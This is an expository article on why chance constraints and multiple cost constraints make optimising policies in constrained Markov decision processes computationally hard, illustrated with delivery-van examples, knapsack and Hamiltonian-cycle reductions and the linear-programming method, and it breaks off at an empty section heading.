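# Why chance constraints and multiple cost constraints make constrained policy optimisation hard to approximate

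## Constrained decision problems and what it means to approximate them

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. An agent's actions earn rewards but also add to one or more costs, each of which must stay within a set budget. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and solving a CMDP means finding the policy that earns the most reward while keeping every cost within its budget. CMDPs have long been used in operations research and control theory, and they are now central to safe reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to act well under safety limits.

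A small change to the constraints can turn an easy constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) into an extremely hard one. If every budget limits an average cost and the policy may randomise, a computer can find the best policy quickly. If instead the total cost may exceed the budget with probability at most 5%, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding even a policy that obeys the limit, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The same is true when the agent has two budgets that it must never exceed.

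### The model

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has to reach another city as fast as possible without running out of fuel. A smaller version of this problem is a delivery van with a ten-litre tank. The state $s$ is the van's situation at a given moment, such as its location and whether the road ahead is open. The planner picks an action $a$, such as a road to take, and the transition probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that this action at step $h$ leads to state $s'$. Each action brings a reward $r_h(s,a)$, here the minutes saved, and a cost $c_h(s,a)$, here the litres burnt. Refuelling counts as a negative cost. The budget $B$ is 10 litres, and the trip ends after a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon. If there were a second budget, for instance for road tolls, the cost and the budget would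 each be a list with one entry per constraint.

The planner's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^{\pi} \le B,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $C^{\pi}$ is whichever measure of cost the constraint uses. A policy that satisfies every constraint exactly is feasible, and $V^*$ stands for the highest value that a feasible policy can reach. The planner knows all the probabilities, rewards and costs in advance, so the difficulty is one of calculation, and more data would not remove it.

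### Four kinds of constraint

"Within budget" can mean several things once costs are random. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets the standard definitions side by side:

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expectation | $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\big] \le B$ |
| Chance | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B\big] \le \delta$ |
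| Almost-sure | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \le B\big] = 1$ |
| Anytime | $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big[\sum_{h=1}^{t} c_h \le B \text{ for every } t \le H\big] = 1$ |

Suppose the van burns 4 litres getting to the foot of a mountain pass. With probability 0.9 the pass is open and the rest of the trip takes another 4 litres, for a total of 8. With probability 0.1 it is closed and the detour takes another 14, for a total of 18. The average is 9 litres, so the plan satisfies the expectation constraint. It also satisfies a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.1$ but violates one with $\delta = 0.05$. It would violate the almost-sure and anytime constraints for any nonzero probability of closure.

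If the van takes on 9 litres at a filling station at the end of the detour, the total on a bad day drops to 9 litres, and the plan passes the expectation, chance and almost-sure tests. It still fails the anytime test, because the running total reached 18 litres before the station, and a van with a ten-litre tank would have run out of fuel on the road. McMahan and Zhu argue for anytime constraints on the grounds that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". When costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so the almost-sure and anytime constraints are equivalent.

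A policy can also satisfy a chance constraint while violating an expectation constraint. If the detour brings the total to 68 litres but the pass closes only 4% of the time, the average is 10.4 litres, which is over budget, but the probability of overspending is 4%, which is within the 5% limit. This happens because a chance constraint does not depend on the size of an overrun. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the two constraints also differ mathematically. The average total is the sum of the average costs of the separate steps, so a planner can compute it knowing only how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is why a linear program can solve the expectation version. The probability of an overrun cannot be split into steps this way because it depends on how costs combine along each whole trip.

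### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in whether they randomise and in how much of the past they use. A deterministic policy never randomises, which restricts what it can do under an expectation constraint. Suppose a van's expected fuel use is capped at 10 litres, and the fast road burns 12 litres and the slow one 8. A van that tosses a coin averages exactly 10, so it may use the fast road half the time, while a deterministic van has to take the slow road every day. There are still practical reasons to use deterministic policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

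McMahan and Zhu prove that, under an anytime constraint, a planner can replace any randomised policy with a deterministic one that obeys the same constraint and earns at least as much reward. Every action the randomised policy might take must already be safe, so the planner can go through the steps in order and, at each one, keep whichever of those actions leads to the most reward.

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though in problems with a horizon, authors often let it depend on the step number too and call it Markovian. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Suppose the first leg of a van's trip burns 4 or 8 litres depending on traffic, and the second offers a fast road for 6 litres or a slow one for 2. Without a fuel gauge, the van must always take the slow road, since the fast one would sometimes empty the tank. With a gauge, it can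 take the fast road whenever the first leg burnt only 4 litres. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps. They use state augmentation to avoid this loss, adding the cost spent so far to the state. A policy that depends only on the step number and the enlarged state is then good enough, but the problem becomes larger, with a separate copy of each state for every fuel total that can occur.

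Sometimes a policy benefits from remembering something other than its past costs. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected future cost from every point the process can reach, and the limit depends on the state at that point. In the paper's example, two equally likely starting states lead to the same later state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit is 0 at one starting state and 1 at the other. A stationary policy must act the same way in the later state wherever the process started, so it has to give up the reward in both cases. A history-dependent policy can take the reward when the process started in the state with a limit of 1.

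A list of what to do after every possible history grows exponentially with the horizon, so a planner often cannot write such a policy down. Gan and Mandal therefore ask for a procedure that quickly computes the right action probabilities for whichever history has occurred.

### NP-hardness and the knapsack problem

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference between checking and finding in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the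 blog Computational Complexity, with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast translation of every instance of X into an instance of Y whose answer gives the answer to X. A fast algorithm for Y would then solve X quickly too, so if X is hard, Y must also be hard. In 1972 Richard Karp showed how to connect a large number of problems through reductions. As Karp recounts in *P Versus NP*, the technique has since shown that a fast algorithm for any one of thousands of problems from science, engineering and commerce would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces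 to it.

The knapsack problem is the hard problem closest to a CMDP. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit, given each item's weight and value. Suppose the van can accept three deliveries, which burn 6, 5 and 5 litres and pay 13, 10 and 10 euros. The 6-litre job pays best per litre, but accepting it leaves too little fuel for another, so the best choice is the other two, which together pay 20 euros. It is easy to check every combination of three jobs, but sixty jobs have about $10^{18}$ combinations.

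McMahan and Zhu turn this into a CMDP with a single state. At step $i$ the agent accepts or refuses delivery $i$. Accepting brings its pay as reward and its fuel as cost, and refusing brings neither. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a set of deliveries, so the best feasible policy solves the knapsack problem. Randomising cannot help, for the reason given above. Finding the best policy under one anytime constraint is therefore NP-hard, even when nothing in the problem is random.

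### Why the size of the numbers matters

There is nevertheless a simple method for knapsack that works well when the weights are small whole numbers. Let $W_i(b)$ be the highest pay available from the first $i$ deliveries with $b$ litres of fuel. If delivery $i$ burns $w_i$ litres and pays $v_i$, then

$$W_i(b) = \max\{\,W_{i-1}(b),\; v_i + W_{i-1}(b - w_i)\,\},$$

where the option of accepting applies only if $w_i \le b$. A computer fills in a table with one row per delivery and one column per possible amount of fuel. For sixty deliveries and a ten-litre tank in whole litres, the table has 660 entries.

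The table grows quickly when costs need more precision. It needs 10,001 columns if the tank is measured in millilitres and more than ten billion if it is measured in nanolitres. Each extra digit of precision makes the numbers in the input one digit longer but the table ten times wider. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers but exponential in their number of digits. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2011) proved that the chance-constrained problem is NP-hard and gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for it. McMahan and Zhu's augmented-state method behaves similarly, and is fast as long as the number of digits in the costs grows only logarithmically with the size of the rest of the problem.

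### The assumption that P ≠ NP

Every hardness result of this kind assumes that P and NP are different, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this leaves P versus NP open because the algebraic model could be much weaker than ordinary computation.

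A month earlier OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses, grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports a bound for OpenAI's algorithm that is still far above polynomial. He adds that the method gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of whether some of a list of numbers add up exactly to a target. Subset Sum is a special case of knapsack, and its best algorithms still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. NP-hardness does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis,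 so the hardness results for CMDPs still hold.

Hardness results, however, are statements about the worst case. Fortnow pointed out in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good software now solves, or comes close to solving, many practical instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are in NP). He treats a proof of hardness as a reason to try other approaches.

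### Four tasks that go by similar names

One approach is to settle for an approximate answer. In a constrained problem, an answer can be approximate in two different ways, and both may apply at once. It may earn less than the best reward, or it may exceed the budget.

| Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best feasible policy | $V^{\pi} = V^*$ | $C^{\pi} \le B$ |
| Find a nearly best feasible policy | $V^{\pi} \ge V^* - \varepsilon$ | $C^{\pi} \le B$ |
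| Find any feasible policy | no requirement | $C^{\pi} \le B$ |
| Find a policy with small slack | $V^{\pi} \ge V^* - \alpha$ | $C^{\pi} \le B + \beta$ |

In the knapsack problem, finding the best load is NP-hard, but finding a feasible load is trivial, since an empty van is feasible. The planner can also find a nearly best load in polynomial time by rounding the payments and leaving the fuel exact. Suppose there are $n$ deliveries, each of which fits in the tank on its own, and the highest single payment is $v_{\max}$. The planner rounds every payment down to a multiple of $\varepsilon v_{\max}/n$, then fills in a table of the least fuel needed to reach each rounded total. Rounding loses at most $\varepsilon v_{\max}$, which is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best total pay. The table needs only about $n^2/\varepsilon$ columns however many digits the numbers have, or a million columns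 for a hundred deliveries and an error of 1%.

An algorithm like this is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS. It returns a feasible solution whose value is within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best, in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$. The error may be a fraction of the best value, as here, or a fixed amount, as in the table of tasks.

The knapsack scheme works because feasible loads are easy to find. When finding any feasible policy is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a feasible policy within a fixed ratio or fixed error of the best reward unless P = NP, even if the guarantee is only a millionth of the best reward. Such an algorithm would have to return a feasible policy whenever one existed, so it would also solve the feasibility problem. With all rewards set to zero, every feasible policy is optimal, and the only task left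 is to find one. McMahan and Zhu conclude that, for two or more anytime constraints, this hardness rules out every non-trivial approximation, not just an FPTAS.

The argument no longer applies if the algorithm may exceed the budget slightly. McMahan's 2025 paper calls a policy an $(\alpha, \beta)$-additive bicriteria approximation if its reward is within $\alpha$ of the best feasible reward and it exceeds the budget by at most $\beta$. Gan and Mandal call the same idea $(\epsilon, \delta)$-optimal, where $\delta$ is the allowed excess cost, not the probability level in a chance constraint. If such an algorithm returns a plan that burns 10.01 litres on a budget of 10, we still don't know whether any plan stays within the budget. The algorithm has not solved the feasibility problem, so the hardness of that problem does not rule it out. Allowing some excess also tends to remove the source of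 the hardness, because reductions from knapsack typically depend on whether a total equals a target exactly or differs from it only in the last digit.

How much the slack helps depends on the scale of the costs. If all costs and the budget are whole numbers, a policy that never spends more than $B + \tfrac{1}{2}$ never spends more than $B$, so an anytime constraint with half a unit of slack is as strict as one with none. This is consistent with the hardness results because the algorithms slow down as the slack shrinks relative to the costs. The running time of the main subroutine in McMahan's 2025 paper contains the factor $(\text{range of costs}/\ell)^m$, where $\ell$ is the unit to which the algorithm rounds and $m$ is the number of constraints. With thirty-digit costs and a rounding unit near 1, that factor is enormous even for a single constraint.

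Papers in this field use "approximable" for both kinds of guarantee, so their results can look contradictory. In the 2024 paper, McMahan describes problems with a chance constraint, or with more than one constraint of the other types, as "provably inapproximable". Three months later, McMahan announced the first proof of polynomial-time approximability for policies under chance constraints. The earlier statement is about policies that obey the constraint exactly, whereas the later one allows slack in both the budget and the probability, so that the probability of spending more than $B + \epsilon$ is at most $\delta + \epsilon$. For the van, with $\delta$ at 5% and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the policy may burn more than 10.01 litres on up to 6% of trips.

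## Constraints on expected cost, with randomised policies

If every budget limits an expected total and the policy may randomise, a planner can compute the best feasible policy exactly in polynomial time, however many budgets there are. The planner searches over how often the agent takes each action in each state, then derives the policy from those frequencies.

### The linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the list of probabilities

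$$q^{\pi}_h(s,a) = \mathbb{P}^{\pi}[s_h = s,\; a_h = a],$$

with one entry for every step, state and action. If the van is at the foot of the pass at step 3 on 80% of trips, and takes the pass road on half of those, the entry for that step, place and road is 0.4. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these entries:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} r_h(s,a)\,q^{\pi}_h(s,a), \qquad C^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} c_h(s,a)\,q^{\pi}_h(s,a).$$

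Both are linear in $q$, meaning that neither multiplies two entries together. They are not linear in the policy's action probabilities. If the van takes the mountain road with probability $x$ and then the toll tunnel with probability $y$, it pays the toll with probability $xy$. The occupancy measure has a single entry for that product.

A list of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if it is non-negative and the probability flows correctly from one step to the next. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, and suppose there are $m$ costs with budgets $B_1,\dots,B_m$. The planner's problem becomes

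$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} r_h(s,a)\,q_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s) && \text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a) && \text{for every } s' \text{ and } h<H,\\
& \sum_{h,s,a} c^{i}_h(s,a)\,q_h(s,a) \le B_i && \text{for } i=1,\dots,m.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program: a linear objective with linear constraints. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) credits the approach to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on CMDPs and gives the formula for turning a solution back into a policy:

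$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} q_h(s,a')}.$$

In a state that the agent never reaches, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

The resulting policy depends only on the step and the current state, but using more of the history would not improve it. Any history-dependent policy also has an occupancy measure, and the formula converts that measure into a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and costs.

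The van's first leg now burns 4 or 8 litres with equal probability, and the van then chooses between a fast road that burns 6 litres and a slow one that burns 2. Its average consumption must not exceed 10 litres. A van with a fuel gauge can take the fast road only after a 4-litre leg, so that it burns exactly 10 litres on every trip. A van without a gauge can toss a coin at the junction, so that it burns 6, 10 or 14 litres, again with an average of 10. Both vans take the fast road half the time, so they have the same occupancy measure and earn the same reward. Under a chance constraint with a budget of 10 litres and $\delta = 0.05$, the van with the gauge would pass, but the van without one would fail because it burns 14 litres on a quarter of its trips.

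### Why extra budgets do little harm

Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this holds for decision processes when the probabilities, rewards and other data are rational numbers, and that the running time depends on the length of the problem's description. Extra digits therefore add far less to the running time than they do with the knapsack table. Measuring fuel in nanolitres lengthens some numbers in the linear program but adds no rows or columns.

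Suppose the van's map has 1,000 locations with five roads out of each, and a trip has 50 steps. The program then has 250,000 variables and 50,000 flow equations. Each budget, such as one for fuel, adds one constraint. The solver either finds a policy that meets every budget or reports that none exists. Finding a feasible policy is therefore easy here, whereas it is NP-hard under two anytime constraints.

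The other property at work is that mixing two feasible policies gives a feasible policy. Suppose the van tosses a coin before setting off, follows policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise follows $\pi_2$. Its expected cost is

$$\lambda C^{\pi_1} + (1-\lambda)\,C^{\pi_2} \le \lambda B + (1-\lambda) B = B,$$

and the same holds for each budget separately. The feasible occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A search can't get stuck at a solution that merely beats its neighbours, because if a better solution exists anywhere, moving towards it improves the reward straight away.

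Choosing between policies by a coin toss also preserves a chance constraint, provided the van follows the chosen policy for the whole trip. If each policy overspends on at most 5% of trips, so does the mixture. But the program still cannot express this constraint, because the two vans above have the same occupancy measure and different probabilities of overspending. Lu and Yi describe the feasible set under a chance constraint as generally nonconvex, which is true when later actions cannot depend on the toss.

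The geometry also limits how much randomising the best policy needs. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that, with no budgets, the corners of the feasible set correspond to deterministic policies. A budget cuts the set and creates new corners, which may be mixtures of the old ones. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner, so with one budget the planner never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study how to split randomised policies into deterministic ones for infinite-horizon problems, where $K$ constraints require at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. A car that should not change lanes at random can therefore pick one of the deterministic policies at random before the trip and follow it throughout.

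A similar limit applies if the agent randomises as it acts. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single constraint, such a policy chooses at random between two actions in at most one state.

### What the average leaves uncontrolled

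The smallest example has one step and two actions. Action $a$ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action $b$ brings neither, and the expected cost must be at most 0.5. The linear program is

$$\max\; q(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(a) + q(b) = 1,\quad q(a) \le 0.5,\quad q \ge 0.$$

Its solution is $q(a) = q(b) = 0.5$, so the best policy tosses a fair coin to choose between $a$ and $b$, and earns 0.5 on average. Half the time it incurs a cost of 1, which is twice the budget, and otherwise it incurs no cost. A deterministic policy would have to choose $b$ and earn nothing.

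Penalising the agent for costs does not remove the need to randomise. If the penalty is below 1 per unit of cost, the agent always prefers $a$ and breaks the constraint. If it is above 1, the agent always prefers $b$. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, and only the budget determines how often to take each. This penalty of 1 solves the dual problem, a second linear program that assigns a penalty per unit of cost to each budget. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the dual for any number of constraints.

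When costs are never negative, a limit on the average gives some protection against large totals. By Markov's inequality, a policy with an average cost of at most $B$ incurs a cost of $kB$ or more with probability at most $1/k$. A planner could ensure that the van burns more than 10 litres on at most 5% of trips by capping its average at half a litre, but the van could then hardly drive at all. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, describes earlier work that replaced limits on probability with limits on the average in this way, and warns that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

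The constraint also applies to the expected total cost from the start of the process. Gan and Mandal give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. The expected number of future collisions from there may be unacceptably high even though the policy meets its overall limit, because most runs never go near the passage. Similarly, low costs early in a run can offset high costs later.

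### Unsafe states

There is one kind of probability that an expectation constraint controls exactly. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider processes with error states, such as a chemical plant overheating, and define risk as the probability of ever entering one. An error state ends the run. They add a dummy final state and charge a cost of 1 when the agent passes into it from an error state, with no cost for anything else. A run then costs 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so

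$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}[\text{the agent enters an error state}] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_h \bar{c}_h\Big],$$

where $\bar{c}_h$ is the new cost. A rule that this probability must not exceed 1% becomes one more line in the linear program.

For the expected cost to equal the probability of failure, each run must incur a cost of 1 at the first failure and nothing after that. If a drone strays into a no-fly zone on 1% of flights and stays for ten steps each time, a cost of 1 for every step in the zone would give an expected cost of 0.1, which is the expected number of steps in the zone and ten times the probability of entering it. When the run continues after the first entry, the planner can add a marker to the state that records whether the drone has already entered the zone, which at most doubles the number of states. Separate limits on $k$ different zones may need $k$ markers and up to $2^k$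 copies of each state. The markers are unnecessary if every failure ends the run.

Many papers call this a chance constraint. Khonji uses the term, as do *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) and *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022). The 2022 paper plans meetings between a drone and a ground vehicle, and assigns a cost of 1 to moving into a failure state. Xu and Mannor, like Lu and Yi, use the same term for the NP-hard version, which concerns accumulated cost. McMahan classes avoiding dangerous states as a special case of expectation constraints.

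The two differ in whether the state shows that a constraint has been violated. Geibel and Wysotzki apply their method to a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the liquid level and the concentrations must stay within set ranges throughout the run with at least a given probability. A controller that observes the level and concentrations can detect a violation as it happens, but a planner cannot tell from a van's location how much fuel it has burnt. The planner could add the running total of fuel to the state and treat every state with a total above 10 litres as an error state, but the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

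The reduction controls only the overall probability of failure. Under a 1% limit, an optimal policy may choose an action that is certain to end in an error state on 1% of runs, just as the coin-tossing policy takes the costly action half the time.

### Different discount factors

Many problems in reinforcement learning have no fixed end. Authors then usually multiply the reward and cost of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, so that the totals stay finite. The occupancy measure becomes

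$$\rho(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}^{\pi}[s_t = s,\; a_t = a],$$

and the flow equations become

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a).$$

The program now needs only one variable for each pair of state and action, and it can still include any number of budgets. However, the discount factor is built into $\rho$, so the reward and all the costs must share it. If reward has a factor of 0.99 and fuel 0.9, the two totals depend on different measures, and neither determines the other. A fixed horizon avoids this problem because $q$ has separate entries for every step, so the planner can multiply each reward and cost by whatever factor applies.

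Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, explain why such problems come up. Production costs fall as a manufacturer learns, and the price of computing power falls as technology improves, but there is no reason for the two to fall at the same rate. Adding the time to the state turns the problem into a standard one, but with infinitely many states. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, they prove that if any feasible policy exists, some optimal policy still has a fairly simple form. It is stationary and deterministic from some step onward, though before then it may randomise and change its rule from step to step. They also give a linear programming method for approximate solutions.

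Discounting makes approximation natural because distant steps add little to the total. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005. A planner can cut the problem off there and solve the fixed-horizon program, though the ignored costs may push a policy slightly over budget unless the planner leaves a margin. Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak (2013) show in *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* that an algorithm can always decide exactly whether a given combination of totals is achievable when each objective has its own discount factor. They prove a polynomial-time bound only for state-dependent discounting that is the same for every objective.

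A limit on unsafe states often creates this mismatch, because the reward is discounted but the probability of failure is not. Geibel and Wysotzki consider discounting the risk as well, which restores the standard form but gives less weight to late failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that is certain to fail at step 50 has a discounted risk of about 0.5% and would meet a 1% limit. In a small grid-world test, they discounted the risk during learning but checked the true risk against the limit at the end, and found the same policy as without discounting.

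Mixing a discounted total with an undiscounted probability can leave a problem with no best policy. In an example from *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), an agent must reach a target with probability one. At each step it can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving at once costs 1. Moving with probability 0.01 at each step has an expected cost of about 0.09, and lowering that probability to 0.001 reduces the expected cost to about 0.01. The agent can always reduce the expected cost by delaying longer, but if it waits forever it never reaches the target. Savas and colleagues prove that, for problems of this kind, a planner can still efficiently find a stationary policy whose expected cost is arbitrarily close to the infimum.

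Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards, Costs, and Discount Factors*, avoid the more complicated policies by searching only stationary deterministic ones. They write this search as a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method also finds the best deterministic policy when there is only one discount factor, but solving mixed integer programs is NP-hard in general.

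## One constraint, with a deterministic policy

If the policy cannot randomise, finding the best one under a single limit on average cost becomes NP-hard. The planner can still find a feasible policy quickly. For expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints, a polynomial-time algorithm can also find a feasible deterministic policy whose value is within any chosen error of the best, as long as the policy may use some memory.

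### Whole deliveries and fractions of deliveries

The three deliveries burn 6, 5 and 5 litres and pay 13, 10 and 10 euros, and the limit is 10 litres. A policy accepts or refuses each delivery in turn. If the limit applies to average consumption and the policy may randomise, the best policy always accepts the 6-litre delivery and accepts one of the 5-litre deliveries on 80% of days. The van then burns 11 litres on 80% of days and 6 litres on the rest, which averages 10, and it earns an average of 21 euros a day. Randomising in effect lets the van carry four-fifths of a delivery. A deterministic policy can only accept whole deliveries, so the best it can do is accept the two 5-litre ones for 20 euros.

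The fractional problem is easy because the planner can sort the deliveries by pay per litre and accept them in that order until the budget runs out. The planner accepts only part of at most one delivery. If each delivery must be accepted whole or rejected, the problem is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

Nothing here is random, so a deterministic policy burns the same amount of fuel every time. That amount is the average and the worst case, and it is also the highest running total because no delivery has a negative cost. The expectation, almost-sure and anytime constraints therefore allow exactly the same deterministic policies, and finding the best one is NP-hard under all three. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions, and whole-number costs and rewards. It stays hard if the costs and rewards cannot depend on the step, because the planner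 can give each delivery its own state.

Khonji notes that the problem with a limit on average cost is NP-hard even with a horizon of two. To see why, suppose that one of $n$ customers calls at random, and the van then accepts or refuses the job. A deterministic policy fixes in advance which customers the van would accept, and each accepted job adds $1/n$ of its pay and fuel to the averages. Choosing the best set of customers is again a knapsack problem, even though the van never makes more than one delivery. Under an anytime constraint, this two-step version is easy because the planner only has to check whether the tank holds enough fuel for each job separately.

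### Hamiltonian cycles

In *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, Feinberg (2000) showed that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a map of towns and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. It is NP-complete, so finding the best deterministic policy for these discounted problems is NP-hard.

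A small construction shows how the two problems are connected. The van starts in its home town, and every step that it spends there brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, both discounted by $\gamma$ per step. A stationary deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so the van eventually repeats the same loop forever. If that loop has $k$ roads and passes through home, the discounted number of visits home is

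$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

If the van never returns, the total is 1. The budget is set to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, where $n$ is the number of towns. Any shorter loop through home exceeds the budget because it brings the van back more often. The best feasible total is therefore $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if a Hamiltonian cycle exists and 1 if it doesn't.

With 100 towns and a discount factor of 0.99, a full tour scores about 1.577, a loop that misses one town scores about 1.587, and a route that never returns scores 1. An algorithm that only guaranteed a feasible policy within 0.5 of the best could therefore be used to decide whether a full tour exists. With $n$ towns and a discount factor of $1 - 1/n$, the gap between a full tour and a route that never returns stays about this wide as $n$ grows. So unless P = NP, there is no FPTAS for the best stationary deterministic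 policy in discounted problems, even when every reward and cost is 0 or 1.

This argument relies on the van's policy having no memory. With memory, the van can follow a loop of 100 roads that visits some towns twice and misses others, earning the same total as a full tour without solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This is why approximation is still possible for deterministic policies with memory.

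*Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* describes the difficulty geometrically. The tours correspond to particular corners of a polytope within the set of discounted occupancy measures. Linear programming can quickly find a corner of this polytope, but that corner may not correspond to a tour.

### When randomising gains nothing

Since a planner can make any randomised policy deterministic under an anytime constraint without losing reward, the problem is just as hard if the policy may randomise. McMahan and Zhu build the deterministic policy $\pi'$ from the randomised policy $\pi$ as follows. After each history $\tau$ that ends in state $s$, the new policy takes

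$$\pi'_h(\tau) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,\pi_h(a\mid\tau)>0}\Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}_{h+1}(\tau,a,c,s')\big]\Big\},$$

which is the action with the highest expected reward among those that $\pi$ might have taken.

The policy $\pi$ can produce every history that $\pi'$ can, so the highest running total under $\pi'$ is no higher than under $\pi$. The expected reward under $\pi'$ is also no lower, because the highest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. McMahan and Zhu prove the claim about costs by working forward from the first step, and the claim about rewards by working backward from the last.

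The same procedure works for an almost-sure constraint, because such a constraint also depends only on which histories are possible. Policy optimisation with one almost-sure constraint is therefore NP-hard for randomised policies too.

The procedure fails for an expectation constraint. It would make the coin-tossing policy from the previous section choose the costly action every time, which would leave the worst-case cost unchanged but double the average cost.

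Anytime constraints also make the best value sensitive to tiny changes in cost. Suppose a van has a ten-litre tank and can make only one delivery, which pays 100 euros. The van can earn 100 euros if the delivery burns exactly 10 litres, but nothing if it burns 10.001. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best value can jump when costs or budgets change, but that it changes smoothly with the rewards. An algorithm that must return a feasible policy can therefore round rewards much more safely than costs.

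### Finding a feasible policy

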